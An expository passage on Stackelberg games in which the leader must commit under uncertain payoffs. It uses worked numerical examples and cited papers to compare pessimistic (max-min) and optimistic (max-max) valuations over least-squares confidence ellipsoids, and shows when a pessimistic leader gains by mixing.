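# Pessimistic and optimistic leader values in Stackelberg games with uncertain payoffs

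## A leader who commits before she knows the payoffs

A Stackelberg game models two parties who act in turn. The leader publicly commits to a course of action, and the follower sees it and then chooses his own. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in 1934 in a study of two rival firms, arguing that a firm gains if it can commit to its output first. Several recent papers use "she" for the leader and "he" for the follower.

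The model now covers much more than rival firms. Liu, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Riemannian Manifold Learning for Stackelberg Games with Neural Flow Representations*, cite ARMOR, a security system at Los Angeles airport, and PROTECT, a similar one at US ports. The leader is the defender, who decides how to guard the site, and the follower is an attacker, who can study the defences before acting. Liu and Rong (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Stackelberg Equilibrium Computation in Newsvendor Pricing Games*, study a supplier who sets a wholesale price and a retailer who then decides how much to order and what to charge customers. Neither firm knows at first how demand depends on price.

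A leader often has to commit before she knows what her commitments are worth. Past rounds may have narrowed the possible payoffs to a range, but she still needs a single number for each commitment to compare them, and a cautious leader and a hopeful one will choose different numbers from the same range.

### One game with known payoffs

A commitment can be pure or mixed. A pure commitment is a single action. A mixed commitment is a set of probabilities over actions, and the follower sees the probabilities without seeing how the draw will come out: an attacker may know that guards search one car in three without knowing whether they will search his. A best response is a follower action that maximises his own expected payoff given the commitment. The leader's problem therefore has two levels. Write x for her commitment, b for his action, and u_L and u_F for the expected payoffs of leader and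 follower. She solves

maximise u_L(x, b(x)) over x, where b(x) maximises u_F(x, b) over b.

The follower's maximisation is nested inside the leader's, so she has to find his best response to every x before she can solve her own problem. A commitment that solves her problem, together with his best response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

In the following game the leader picks a row and the follower a column. Each cell gives her payoff first and his second.

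| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top gives the leader a higher payoff than Bottom whichever column the follower picks. If they moved at the same time, she would play Top, he would play Left, and she would get 2. If she instead commits to Bottom before he moves, he prefers Right, which gives him 1 instead of 0, and she gets 3. She does better by committing to the row that looks worse because the commitment changes what he does.

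She can do better still by mixing. Suppose she plays Top with probability p. He then gets p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so he plays Right whenever p is at most 1/2. While he plays Right, she gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is highest at p = 1/2, where she gets 3.5. Above 1/2 he switches to Left and her payoff falls to 1 + p, which never exceeds 2. The equilibrium commitment is therefore to play Top with probability 1/2.

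The gain over 2 reflects a general result. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those she could reach in equilibrium if both players moved at once. The result depends on the leader being able to randomize. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, a leader who commits to heads always loses, but one who commits to a fair toss does as well as she would in simultaneous play.

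At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent. The figure of 3.5 assumes that he then plays Right; if he played Left, the leader would earn 1.5. Under favourable tie-breaking, an indifferent follower does what is best for the leader, and the result is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Under adverse tie-breaking he does what is worst for her, and the result is called a weak one. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) adopt the favourable rule, as most authors do, and note that it guarantees that an optimal commitment exists. Under the adverse rule the game above has none: she can earn 3.49 with p = 0.49, and 3.499 with p = 0.499, but she never reaches 3.5. This hardly matters if she knows the payoffs exactly, because she can set p slightly below 1/2 so that he strictly prefers Right. But the point at which he is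 indifferent depends on his payoffs, so she needs to know them to choose such a p.

### Payoffs she has to estimate

A leader may not know her own payoffs, the follower's payoffs, or both. Much of the earlier work on learning in these games assumed that she knows the payoffs of every type of follower she might meet. Bollini and colleagues object that in a security game this would mean knowing which targets every possible attacker prefers.

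Whichever payoffs the leader doesn't know, she needs some structure to learn them, because with many actions she cannot try every combination of her action and the follower's. The standard structure is linear rewards. A feature vector φ(a, b) describes her action a and his action b, and the expected payoff is θ · φ(a, b), a weighted sum of the features with fixed, unknown weights θ. Liu and colleagues give the leader a weight vector θ_A and the follower a weight vector θ_B, and add zero-mean random noise to every payoff.

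The small game fits this form in more than one way. The simplest feature vector has one entry for each cell of the table, equal to 1 if that cell occurred and 0 otherwise. Her weights, in the order Top-Left, Top-Right, Bottom-Left, Bottom-Right, are then (2, 4, 1, 3). A mixed commitment that he answers with Right has the average features (0, p, 0, 1 − p), and the weighted sum is 3 + p, as before. Her payoff also equals 1, plus 1 if she plays Top, plus 2 if he plays Right. This description uses only three features, so she could observe three cells and work out the fourth. The reason to assume linearity is that it lets her infer the payoffs of unseen outcomes from those she has seen.

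The short description fails for the follower. He earns 1 in two opposite corners and 0 in the other two, and no sum of a row effect and a column effect gives that pattern. If a leader fitted such a sum anyway, with data spread evenly over the cells, she would estimate his payoff at 1/2 everywhere. She would conclude that he is always indifferent between the columns, and more data would only make her more confident. Everything that follows depends on the features being rich enough. Liu and colleagues try to ensure this by training a neural network to produce the features before play begins. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) instead derives the linear form from the game itself, recasting a game with several followers as a linear problem and applying an existing algorithm for such problems.

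Given the features, the leader estimates θ from the rounds already played. Regularised least squares picks the weights that best fit the observed payoffs, with a small penalty on large weights so that a unique answer exists even when some features have never appeared. If the rows of a matrix X are the feature vectors of past rounds and Y lists the payoffs, the estimate is

θ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

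where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

The estimate will be wrong by some amount, and the leader needs a limit on how wrong. The confidence ball is the set of all parameters within a stated distance of θ̂, with the distance chosen so that the true θ lies inside with high probability. Lecture slides by Kakade use the term for exactly this kind of region, with the estimate as its centre and a matrix that gives its shape. The version in most common use comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. Let V = λI + XᵀX. Their ball contains every θ for which

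√[(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂)] ≤ R √(2 log(√(det V / det λI) / δ)) + √λ · S.

R measures the size of the noise, S is the upper bound the leader assumes in advance on the length of the true θ, and δ is the probability of failure she accepts.

The matrix V on the left makes the ball an ellipsoid. V grows in the directions of past feature vectors, so the inequality allows only small errors in well-tried directions but large ones in untried directions. For example, suppose the leader uses the four-cell features with λ = 1, R = 1, S = 6 and δ = 0.05, and that she knows the follower's payoffs and is learning only her own. In each of 123 rounds she commits to Top with probability 1/5 and he plays Right. The draws come out as 24 Tops and 99 Bottoms, and the right-hand side of the inequality is 9.72. If the noise averages out, what she knows about her payoffs is as follows.

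| Outcome | Times it occurred | True payoff to her | Estimate | Largest error the ball allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-Left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9.72 |
| Top-Right | 24 | 4 | 3.84 | 1.94 |
| Bottom-Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9.72 |
| Bottom-Right | 99 | 3 | 2.97 | 0.97 |

The ellipsoid is ten times as long in the Top-Left direction as in the Bottom-Right one. For the two outcomes that never occurred, the permitted error of 9.72 exceeds the limit of 6 that she assumed at the start, so she has learned nothing about them from the data. For outcomes that did occur, the permitted error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the count. If Bottom-Right had occurred 399 times instead of 99, its permitted error would drop from 0.97 to about 0.49. These error bounds are cautious because the formula has to hold for any pattern of play.

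The table has gaps because the leader chooses only the row, while the follower's best response determines the column. This problem is specific to Stackelberg games, since a single decision-maker with unknown payoffs can try any option. The leader will see the follower play Left only if she commits to Top with probability above 1/2, and under the true payoffs she then earns at most 2 in a round where she could have earned 3.5.

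*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), a longer paper by the same three researchers, shows that for any feature vector x, the error in the predicted payoff is at most √(xᵀV⁻¹x) times the same right-hand side. The uncertainty about a commitment thus depends on which outcomes it leads to and how often those have occurred before.

Liu and colleagues center their ball on the true parameter instead of the estimate. Distance is symmetric, so the estimate lies within r of the truth exactly when the truth lies within r of the estimate, and the probability is the same. But during a game, the leader can use only a ball around the estimate, because she does not know the true parameter.

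### What "with probability 1 − δ" promises

The guarantee describes how often the procedure succeeds. Suppose a thousand leaders played separate games of this kind, each with fresh noise, and each computed her balls with δ = 0.05. The bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues holds for all rounds at once, so about 950 or more of the leaders would have the true θ inside every ball they computed, however long they played and whenever they stopped. The bound also remains valid when each commitment depends on earlier results, as a learning leader's commitments do. Ordinary formulas for confidence intervals do not allow for that dependence, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list several earlier papers with errors caused by overlooking it.

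A particular leader cannot tell whether she is among the 950. Her own ball either contains the true parameter or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* calls it a common fallacy to believe that one computed 95 per cent interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the random procedure from the fixed interval it produces. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found articles that presented versions of this fallacy as the correct interpretation.

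The ball contains the parameters that remain possible, but the leader has no probabilities for them. A point near the centre fits the data better than one near the edge, but the guarantee does not imply that it is more likely by any particular amount, so she has no weights with which to average her payoff over the ball. She could get weights by choosing a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter was before any data came in, and computing a Bayesian posterior from it. But the prior is a further assumption, and a leader facing an unfamiliar follower may have little to base it on.

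### Measuring what ignorance costs

When the game repeats over many rounds, Stackelberg regret measures the price of not knowing. It is the payoff from the best commitment under the true parameters, minus what the leader earned, summed over rounds:

R_T = Σ [u_L(x*, b(x*)) − u_L(x_t, b(x_t))], for t = 1 to T,

where x* is the best commitment and x_t the one she made in round t. The payoffs are expected ones, so luck in the noise does not count for or against her. The definition takes the follower to be myopic, meaning that he maximises his payoff in the current round only. Liu and Rong use a looser version that sets the same benchmark against whatever the follower actually did, since their retailer is still learning too.

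In the small game, a leader who always commits to Bottom earns 3 a round, 0.5 less than the optimum, and so loses 50 over a hundred rounds. If she always commits to Top, she loses 150 over the same period. Committing to p = 0.49 loses her only 0.01 a round, but p = 0.51 makes the follower choose Left, and she loses 1.99. An algorithm is "no-regret" if R_T grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. The leader cannot compute her own regret as she plays, because x* depends on the parameters she is trying to learn.

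The leader has to commit again in round 124, and she has the ball to guide her. The limit on prediction errors implies that an even mixture, which he answers with Right, is worth between 2.32 and 4.49 to her, and that Bottom for certain is worth between 2.00 and 3.94. She has no data on Top for certain, which he would answer with Left, and the ball allows any payoff from −9.72 to 9.72. A max-min leader ranks commitments by their lowest possible values and puts Top last, while a max-max leader ranks them by their highest and puts Top first. Which value should the leader assign to a commitment when many payoffs remain possible?

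## The worst-case and best-case values when only the leader's own payoffs are uncertain

A leader who knows the follower's payoffs but is still learning her own can predict his best response b(x) to every commitment x, but she doesn't know what the outcome is worth to her. For example, a supplier may know how much a retailer will order at each wholesale price but not yet know what it costs her to fill the orders.

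Because the leader knows how the follower will respond, each commitment x has a known feature vector φ(x), averaged over her random draw if x is mixed. Her expected payoff is θ · φ(x), and she knows only that θ probably lies in the confidence ball.

### Two values from the same ball

Liu and colleagues define one value for a pessimistic leader and one for an optimistic leader:

max-min value = maximum over x of [ minimum over θ in the ball of θ · φ(x) ]

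max-max value = maximum over x of [ maximum over θ in the ball of θ · φ(x) ]

The max-min value is the highest payoff the leader can guarantee against every parameter in the ball. The max-max value is the highest payoff she could get if the most favourable parameter in the ball were the true one. Both definitions also include a separate ball for the follower's payoffs, which shrinks to a single point when the leader knows those payoffs.

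The max-min value takes the minimum separately for each commitment, so the worst parameter can differ from one commitment to the next. The true θ is fixed and does not respond to the leader's choice; the minimum only measures how badly each commitment could turn out. The max-max value maximises over both the commitment and the parameter, so she can choose them together. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use this rule for a single decision-maker with unknown linear payoffs. In each round, their algorithm finds the pair of parameter and action with the highest predicted payoff and plays that action.

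Liu and colleagues centre the ball on the true parameter, which the leader doesn't know, so she can't compute either value as they define it. She has to use the ball around her estimate θ̂ instead.

When the ball is centred at the leader's true payoffs, the payoff of the best commitment always lies between the max-min and max-max values. When it is centred at an estimate, this is guaranteed only if the ball contains the true payoffs, which has probability at least 1 − δ.

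The second change concerns the width of a commitment, the difference between its best-case and worst-case payoffs over the ball. If the ball is centred on the true payoffs, the worst case of a commitment with width w is exactly w/2 below its true payoff. If the ball is centred on the estimate, the estimated payoff can be too high or too low by up to w/2, so the worst case can be anywhere from the true payoff to w below it. A pessimistic leader can therefore undervalue a commitment by twice as much as the definition of Liu and colleagues implies. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets*, allow for this when they study a learner who must choose from past data without experimenting. They draw a region of radius β/2 around the estimate and use the fact that everything in it is then within β of the truth.

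### Removing the inner problem

The leader doesn't have to search the ball to find the worst and best cases. Suppose the ball contains every θ within distance r of θ̂. Any such θ equals θ̂ + d, where the error d has size at most r, and the payoff splits into two parts:

θ · φ(x) = θ̂ · φ(x) + d · φ(x).

The first part is the estimated payoff, which is the same for every θ in the ball, so only d · φ(x) varies. If the ball is round, this product is smallest when d has length r and points in the opposite direction to φ(x), where it equals −r times the length of φ(x). It is largest when d has length r and points in the same direction as φ(x).

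For a ball of another shape, let ‖·‖ be the norm that measures distance in it. The dual norm of φ, written ‖φ‖\*, is the largest value that d · φ can take over all d with ‖d‖ at most 1. Scaling the errors up to size r multiplies this by r, and since the ball is symmetric, the smallest value is the same number with a minus sign. So

worst case of x = θ̂ · φ(x) − r ‖φ(x)‖\*

best case of x = θ̂ · φ(x) + r ‖φ(x)‖\*

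and the width of x is 2r ‖φ(x)‖\*. The max-min leader maximises the first expression over x and the max-max leader maximises the second. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026), a paper on decisions based on unreliable predictions, treats the formula as a standard result. It minimises costs, so there the worst case adds the penalty. Li and colleagues derive the same expression for their learner, with the features averaged over the situations the learner will face.

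The round ball is its own dual, so ‖φ‖\* is the ordinary length of φ. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use an ellipsoidal ball, in which the size of an error d is √(dᵀVd). The dual norm is then √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), because any error d in the ball of radius r can be written as d = r V^(−1/2) u, where u has length at most one. This gives d · φ = r u · (V^(−1/2) φ), which is the round case with V^(−1/2) φ in place of φ.

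*RobustOPT* (2026), which presents a system for people and AI to build optimisation models together, uses this substitution to find the worst return over an ellipsoid. It also warns of an easy mistake when factorising the ellipsoid's matrix as Q = LLᵀ. The penalty is the length of Lᵀφ, and using Lφ generally gives the wrong answer.

The factor √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) already appeared in the limit on prediction errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that imposing this limit for every possible feature vector is equivalent to confining θ to the ellipsoid.

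### How far apart the two values are

The max-min leader commits to x_min, and the max-max leader commits to x_max. The gap between the two values is the leader's best-case payoff from x_max minus the worst-case payoff from x_min.

No commitment has a higher best case than x_max, so the gap is at least the best case of x_min minus its worst case, which is the width of x_min. No commitment has a higher worst case than x_min, so the gap is at most the best case of x_max minus its worst case, which is the width of x_max. Therefore

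width of x_min ≤ max-max value − max-min value ≤ width of x_max.

The argument does not use linearity or the shape of the ball. It also implies that the optimistic leader never picks a narrower commitment than the pessimistic leader.

The small game from the previous section shows how loose these bounds can be. After her 123 rounds at a one-fifth chance of Top, the leader's worst case for any probability p of Top up to 1/2, which the follower answers with Right, is

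2.97 + 0.87p − 9.72 √(p²/25 + (1 − p)²/100),

which is highest near p = 0.375. Above 1/2 he plays Left, and her worst case is below −6.8. The two leaders therefore choose as follows.

| | Probability of Top | Worst case | Best case | Width | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min leader | 0.375 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 1.90 | 3.375 |
| Max-max leader | 1 | −9.72 | 9.72 | 19.44 | 2 |

The gap is 9.72 − 2.35 = 7.37, well above the smaller width and well below the larger one. In this round the pessimist earns 0.125 less than the optimum of 3.5, while the optimist earns 1.5 less but learns something about a row she had never tried for certain. Whether that information is worth the lower payoff depends on how many rounds remain.

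### When the attitude changes the commitment

The formulas reduce the choice to a trade-off between a commitment's estimated payoff and its norm. Suppose one commitment has an estimated payoff of 3 and a norm of 1, and another has an estimated payoff of 2.8 and a norm of 0.5. With a radius of 0.1, both leaders choose the first. The pessimist switches to the second once the radius exceeds (3 − 2.8)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, where both commitments have a worst-case payoff of 2.6. The optimist never switches, because the first commitment has both the higher estimate and the larger norm.

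If the second commitment had a norm of 2 instead, the pessimist would choose the first at every radius, and the optimist would switch to the second once the radius exceeded 0.2. In general, as the radius grows, the pessimist moves towards commitments with smaller norms and the optimist towards commitments with larger ones.

The worst case of each commitment falls linearly as the radius grows, at a rate equal to the commitment's norm. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* uses this when the options form a polytope and the norm's unit ball has flat faces, like a cube. The range of radii then splits into finitely many intervals, and a single decision is optimal throughout each one. If the ball is round, the pessimist's choice can change smoothly with the radius.

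If every commitment has the same width, pessimistic and optimistic leaders rank the commitments identically, because the pessimist subtracts the same number from every estimate and the optimist adds it. This happens, for example, when the leader uses only pure commitments, the feature vectors have length one, and the ball is round. Both leaders then pick the pure commitment with the highest estimated payoff, and the two values differ by exactly 2r. Liu and colleagues design their feature map so that every pair of actions has a feature vector of length one, so their pure commitments satisfy the length condition.

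The condition that the ball be round is harder to meet. In the small game, playing Top for certain and playing Bottom for certain both have features of length one, but Top's width is 19.44 and Bottom's is 1.94, because the leader has data on what follows Bottom and not on what follows Top. A ball built from data is round only if the leader has explored all directions equally. She can instead replace the ellipsoid with a round ball large enough to contain it, but she then loses what she knows about which commitments are well tested.

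### A pessimist can gain by mixing

Now suppose the ball is round and all pure commitments have features of length one, but the leader may mix. For example, let her have two actions with feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the follower respond the same way whatever she does. Her estimate is θ̂ = (0.5, 0.5) and the ball's radius is 0.4. If she plays the first action with probability p, the average features are (p, 1 − p), with length √(p² + (1 − p)²).

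| Commitment | Length of features | Estimated payoff | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action for certain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| First action with probability 3/4 | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Even mixture | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.783 |
| Second action for certain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The max-min leader chooses the even mixture, and the max-max leader chooses either action with certainty. The gap between their values is 0.683, between the two widths of 0.566 and 0.8.

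The estimated payoff is 0.5 in every row, so the whole difference comes from the ball. If the leader commits to the first action, the worst parameter is (0.1, 0.5), and if she commits to the second, it is (0.5, 0.1). Mixing protects her because the two estimates cannot both be off by 0.4 at once: the point (0.1, 0.1) is 0.566 from the estimate and so outside the ball. The worst parameter for the even mixture is about (0.217, 0.217).

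The pessimist's choice also depends on where the ball is centred. The true parameter could be (0.78, 0.22), which is 0.396 from the estimate. If the ball were centred there, as Liu and colleagues define it, the pessimist would play the first action for certain, with a worst case of 0.38. A leader who has only her estimate mixes evenly and earns 0.5, while the first action would have earned her 0.78.

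For any fixed θ, the leader's payoff is linear in the average features. Her worst-case payoff is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. Its value at a mixture is at least the weighted average of its values at the pure commitments, and it can be highest at a mixture. Her best-case payoff is the maximum of the same functions, so it is convex and always reaches its highest value at a corner. Uncertainty about θ alone therefore gives an optimistic leader no reason to mix.

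Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, prove a broader result for decision-makers who do not know the probabilities they face. For any ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a problem in which some random decision strictly beats every deterministic one.

Mixing insures the leader because θ does not depend on which action she draws. If the worst θ could be chosen after the draw, each action would be worth 0.1, and so would the mixture. In the formula, this is the difference between the norm of the average features, which is 0.707, and the average of the norms, which is 1. The norm of the average is never larger than the average of the norms. Li and colleagues use this inequality to compare their guarantee, which takes the norm of the average, with an earlier one by Xie and others, which averages the norms.

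Stackelberg leaders also mix to steer the follower's response, which they may do without any uncertainty, as in the small game with known payoffs. An optimist may mix for this reason too. If she considered only commitments that the follower answers with Right, she would choose p = 1/2, the highest probability of Top that he still answers that way. The pessimist's p = 0.375 lies strictly inside the range he answers with Right, so she mixes only to insure against uncertainty. She moves part of the way from the well-tested mixture of p = 1/5 towards Top, which has the higher estimated payoff.

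The follower can also respond to a mixed commitment with an action he would not choose against any of the pure actions in it. The averaging argument then fails, because the mixture's features are no longer an average of those of the pure commitments. The argument still applies separately to each set of commitments that he answers in the same way.

### How much the insurance depends on the shape of the ball

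Li and colleagues study a family of regions that ranges from diamonds through round balls to cubes, and the hedging example has a different result for each. Suppose each region extends 0.4 from the estimate along each axis.

| Region | What it assumes about the errors | Norm in the penalty | Worst case, pure | Worst case, even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Their sizes add up to at most 0.4 | Largest feature | 0.1 | 0.3 |
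| Circle | Their squares add up to at most 0.4² | Length | 0.1 | 0.217 |
| Square | Each is at most 0.4 | Sum of the features' sizes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The square includes the parameter (0.1, 0.1), and mixing doesn't help. A leader who puts a separate error bar on each payoff and assumes they all take their worst values at once is using the square, so she sees no reason to mix.

The table exaggerates the contrast, because regions of equal reach are not equally likely to contain the truth. Suppose the errors in the two weights are independent and Gaussian, each with standard error s. A circle of radius 2.45s contains the truth 95 per cent of the time, and so does a square that extends 2.24s in each direction. The worst case of the even mixture is 1.73s below its estimate with the circle and 2.24s below with the square, while the worst case of a pure commitment is slightly better with the square.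 Hedging does help here, because two independent estimates are rarely both far too high, and only the circle accounts for this.

A leader who uses looser formulas for the radius may lose that gain. In two dimensions, the radii that Li and colleagues prove valid make the circle √2 times as wide as the square. The even mixture then has the same worst case under both regions, and the circle's only effect is to make the pure commitments look worse. With the square, the leader would get the same guarantee without mixing.

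Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, give some evidence on how much the shape of the uncertainty region matters. They consider an investor who divides money among ten assets using 300 months of past returns. The investor's problem resembles the leader's when the follower's response is fixed, since the market does not react to one portfolio. They compare an ellipsoid around the average returns with two other regions, one of which lets each return fall to a lower limit but caps the total shortfall across assets.

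On the original data, the ellipsoid gave portfolios almost as good as those of an exact model that knew the distribution of returns, while the capped region gave cautious ones. When they perturbed each return by up to 2 per cent, the results for the ellipsoid got substantially worse and those for the capped region barely changed. The perturbed results come from a single random trial, though they call it typical. They conclude that worst-case decisions need not be overly conservative, but that the user has to understand the region to choose it well.

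### Whether the leader can stick to pure commitments

Liu and colleagues state as a lemma that the leader's optimal strategy on their sphere is pure. In their construction, the leader's action fixes some of the angles that locate a point on the sphere, and the follower's action fixes the rest. They argue that the points available under the leader's action and those available under the follower's action have exactly one point in common. Moving away from that point increases the distance along the sphere, which lowers the payoff by an earlier lemma, so no mixed strategy can do better.

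The earlier lemma measures distance from one objective vector, the direction in which the payoff rises fastest. The max-min problem has no single objective vector, because the worst θ changes with the commitment, so the proof doesn't carry over, although the conclusion might still hold.

The hedging example tests this. Its two feature vectors have length one and its ball is round, yet the pessimist mixes because the leader has no actions elsewhere on the sphere. A third action with features (0.707, 0.707), halfway along the arc between the other two, would have an estimated payoff of 0.707 and a worst case of 0.307, which beats the even mixture's 0.217. A mixture of two points on a sphere lies inside it, so it gives up some estimated payoff compared with the point on the surface in the same direction.

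A short calculation shows when a pure commitment is enough. Let φ₁ be the features of the pure commitment with the highest estimated payoff, and let φ₂ be those of any other. Assume a round ball, features of length one, and a follower who responds to mixtures as he does to the pure actions in them. The worst parameter for φ₁ is θ̂ − rφ₁. If no other action earns more than φ₁ under that parameter, no mixture does either, so the pure commitment already gives the best guarantee. If another action does earn more, shifting a little probability towards it raises the worst case. The pessimist therefore stays pure exactly when, for every φ₂,

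θ̂ · φ₁ − θ̂ · φ₂ ≥ r (1 − φ₁ · φ₂).

The left side is the first action's estimated lead over the second. The right side grows with the radius r and with the angle between the two actions' feature vectors. If those vectors are at right angles, the lead must be at least r for the leader not to mix. In the hedging example the lead is zero and the radius is 0.4, so she mixes. If the estimate were (0.95, 0.5), the lead would be 0.45 and she would play only the first action.

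When the leader has a pure action that points in the same direction as θ̂, the condition requires only that θ̂ be at least as long as the radius, or equivalently that zero not be strictly inside the ball. This is the best case for the lemma, and the condition still fails early in learning, when the ball is large.

The failure can occur on the sphere that Liu and colleagues use. The sphere has radius one, and the leader chooses the longitude and the follower the latitude. The follower wants to be as close as possible to the point where the equator meets longitude zero, so he stays on the equator for any longitude within 90 degrees of it. Suppose the leader's estimate points in the same direction but has length 0.3, and the uncertainty radius is 0.4. Her best pure commitment is longitude zero, with an estimated payoff of 0.3 and a worst case of −0.1. If she commits to choosing 89 degrees east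 or 89 degrees west with equal probability, he still stays on the equator, but the average feature vector has length 0.017 and her worst case is −0.002. A search restricted to pure commitments would find a worst case of −0.1 at best, although she can guarantee a payoff as close to zero as she likes by mixing.

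## When the follower's payoffs are uncertain

So far the leader has known the follower's payoffs and could predict his response to any commitment, but often she is unsure of them. A port's defenders may not know which target an attacker values most, and a supplier may not know what it costs a retailer to hold stock. A small error about her own payoffs only slightly changes how much a commitment seems to be worth, but a small error about the follower's can lead her to expect the wrong action from him. Her payoff may then be much lower than she expected.

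### What a leader can be optimistic about

Writers on Stackelberg games use "optimistic" and "pessimistic" in at least four senses. In the oldest, an optimistic leader assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a pessimistic leader assumes that the follower breaks them against the leader. *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* by Leitmann (1978) is the usual reference for the pessimistic rule. *Lower Stackelberg equilibria* by Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2024) also describes an intermediate rule, under which the leader assigns probabilities to the follower's best responses.

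These attitudes can lead to different commitments even when the leader knows every payoff. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa's *Algorithmic game theory* give an example with two firms that sell the same good in whole units. The price is 10 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. If the leader makes four units, the follower earns 2 whether he makes one unit or two, but she earns 8 if he makes one and 4 if he makes two. If she makes three units, his only best response is to make two, and she earns 6. So an optimistic leader makes four units and a pessimistic leader makes three.

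A leader can also doubt that the follower maximises his payoff exactly. Yu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems*, considers every response that gives the follower a payoff within a small ε of his best. The optimistic value of a commitment is the leader's best outcome over those responses, and the pessimistic value is her worst. The gap never shrinks as ε increases, and it can be positive even when the follower has a unique best response. When ε is zero, the two values can differ only if he has more than one best response.

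The other two senses of "optimistic" and "pessimistic" concern unknown parameters. The previous section covered a ball for the leader's own payoffs, where she knows the follower's action but not its value to her. When the ball is for the follower's payoffs, an optimistic leader assumes the parameter that leads him to the response best for her, and a pessimistic leader assumes the one that leads him to the worst. If that ball shrinks to a point, the only remaining uncertainty is again how he breaks ties.

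### Whether the follower knows his own payoffs

A ball around the follower's parameter can describe what the leader doesn't know or what neither player knows. Goerigk, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Connections between Robust and Bilevel Optimization*, separate the two cases by the order of events. A "wait-and-see" follower chooses after the uncertainty has gone, so he responds to the true parameter. Written for a leader who maximises, her problem is

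maximise over x [ minimum over θ in the range of [ maximum over b in B(x, θ) of u_L(x, b) ] ],

where B(x, θ) is the set of his best responses when his parameter is θ. This leader is pessimistic about his parameter and optimistic about ties, so the attitudes are separate choices.

A "here-and-now" follower chooses before he learns the parameter. In the version that Goerigk and colleagues study, he protects himself against every parameter in the range. What he does doesn't depend on the true parameter, so a leader who knows the range can predict his choice exactly by solving his problem herself.

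Liu and colleagues also assume a follower who faces a ball of his own, but their follower is optimistic and chooses his action and the most favourable parameter together. The maximum over his ball in their definitions therefore represents his optimism about his own payoff, and their pessimistic and optimistic leaders both face this same follower. Below, the follower is myopic and knows his payoffs, and the ball describes only the leader's uncertainty.

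### Plausible responses

A follower action is a plausible response to a commitment x if it is a best response for at least one parameter in the follower's ball. If the ball contains the true parameter, his actual best response is plausible. A pessimistic leader values x by the worst plausible response and an optimistic leader by the best.

A plausible response may not be his true best response, but it can't be much worse for him. Let θ be his true parameter, b\* his true best response to x, and b any plausible response, which is best under some other parameter θ′ in the ball. Write d = φ(x, b\*) − φ(x, b) for the difference in features. Choosing b instead of b\* would cost him θ · d. Because b is best under θ′, we know that θ′ · d ≤ 0, and subtracting a number that is zero or negative can't reduce the total, so

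cost to him = θ · d ≤ θ · d − θ′ · d = (θ − θ′) · d.

Both parameters lie within r of the centre of the ball, so they are at most 2r apart, and the definition of the dual norm gives

cost to him ≤ 2r ‖φ(x, b\*) − φ(x, b)‖\*.

A ball of parameters thus gives a set of near-best responses. The leader can't evaluate the follower's loss under the true θ, but she can evaluate it under her estimate, which is at most r from every parameter in the ball. Under the estimate, the follower loses at most r ‖d‖\* by playing a plausible response, where d is now taken between that response and the action that is best under the estimate.

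With two follower actions, the reverse also holds, so an action whose payoff under the estimate is within r ‖d‖\* of the best is itself best for some parameter in the ball. With three actions, this can fail. Suppose that, for some commitment, the follower's actions have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), the estimate is (0.5, 0.5), and the ball is Euclidean with radius 0.1. Under the estimate, the third action's payoff is 0.05 below the best, which is within the limit of 0.071. But both weights are positive everywhere in the ball, so the third action always gives him 0.45 of their sum while one of the others gives at least half, and he never chooses it. A leader who guards against every near-best response therefore sometimes guards against one that no follower with a parameter in her ball would choose.

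### A game with one uncertain payoff

In the following version of the small game, the leader knows every payoff except the one the follower gets at Bottom-Right. She knows only that this payoff, γ, lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, γ |

The Pisa slides include nearly the same game with γ unspecified, but they consider only pure commitments. The size of γ matters only when the leader commits to a mixed strategy. If she commits to Bottom, the follower plays Right for any positive γ, and she gets 3.

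If the leader plays Top with probability p, the follower gets p from Left and γ(1 − p) from Right. He plays Right if p is at most γ/(1 + γ) and Left otherwise. As before, she earns 3 + p when he plays Right and 1 + p when he plays Left. She wants the highest p at which he still plays Right, but she doesn't know that threshold, which is 4/9 if γ is 0.8, 1/2 if γ is 1 and 6/11 if γ is 1.2.

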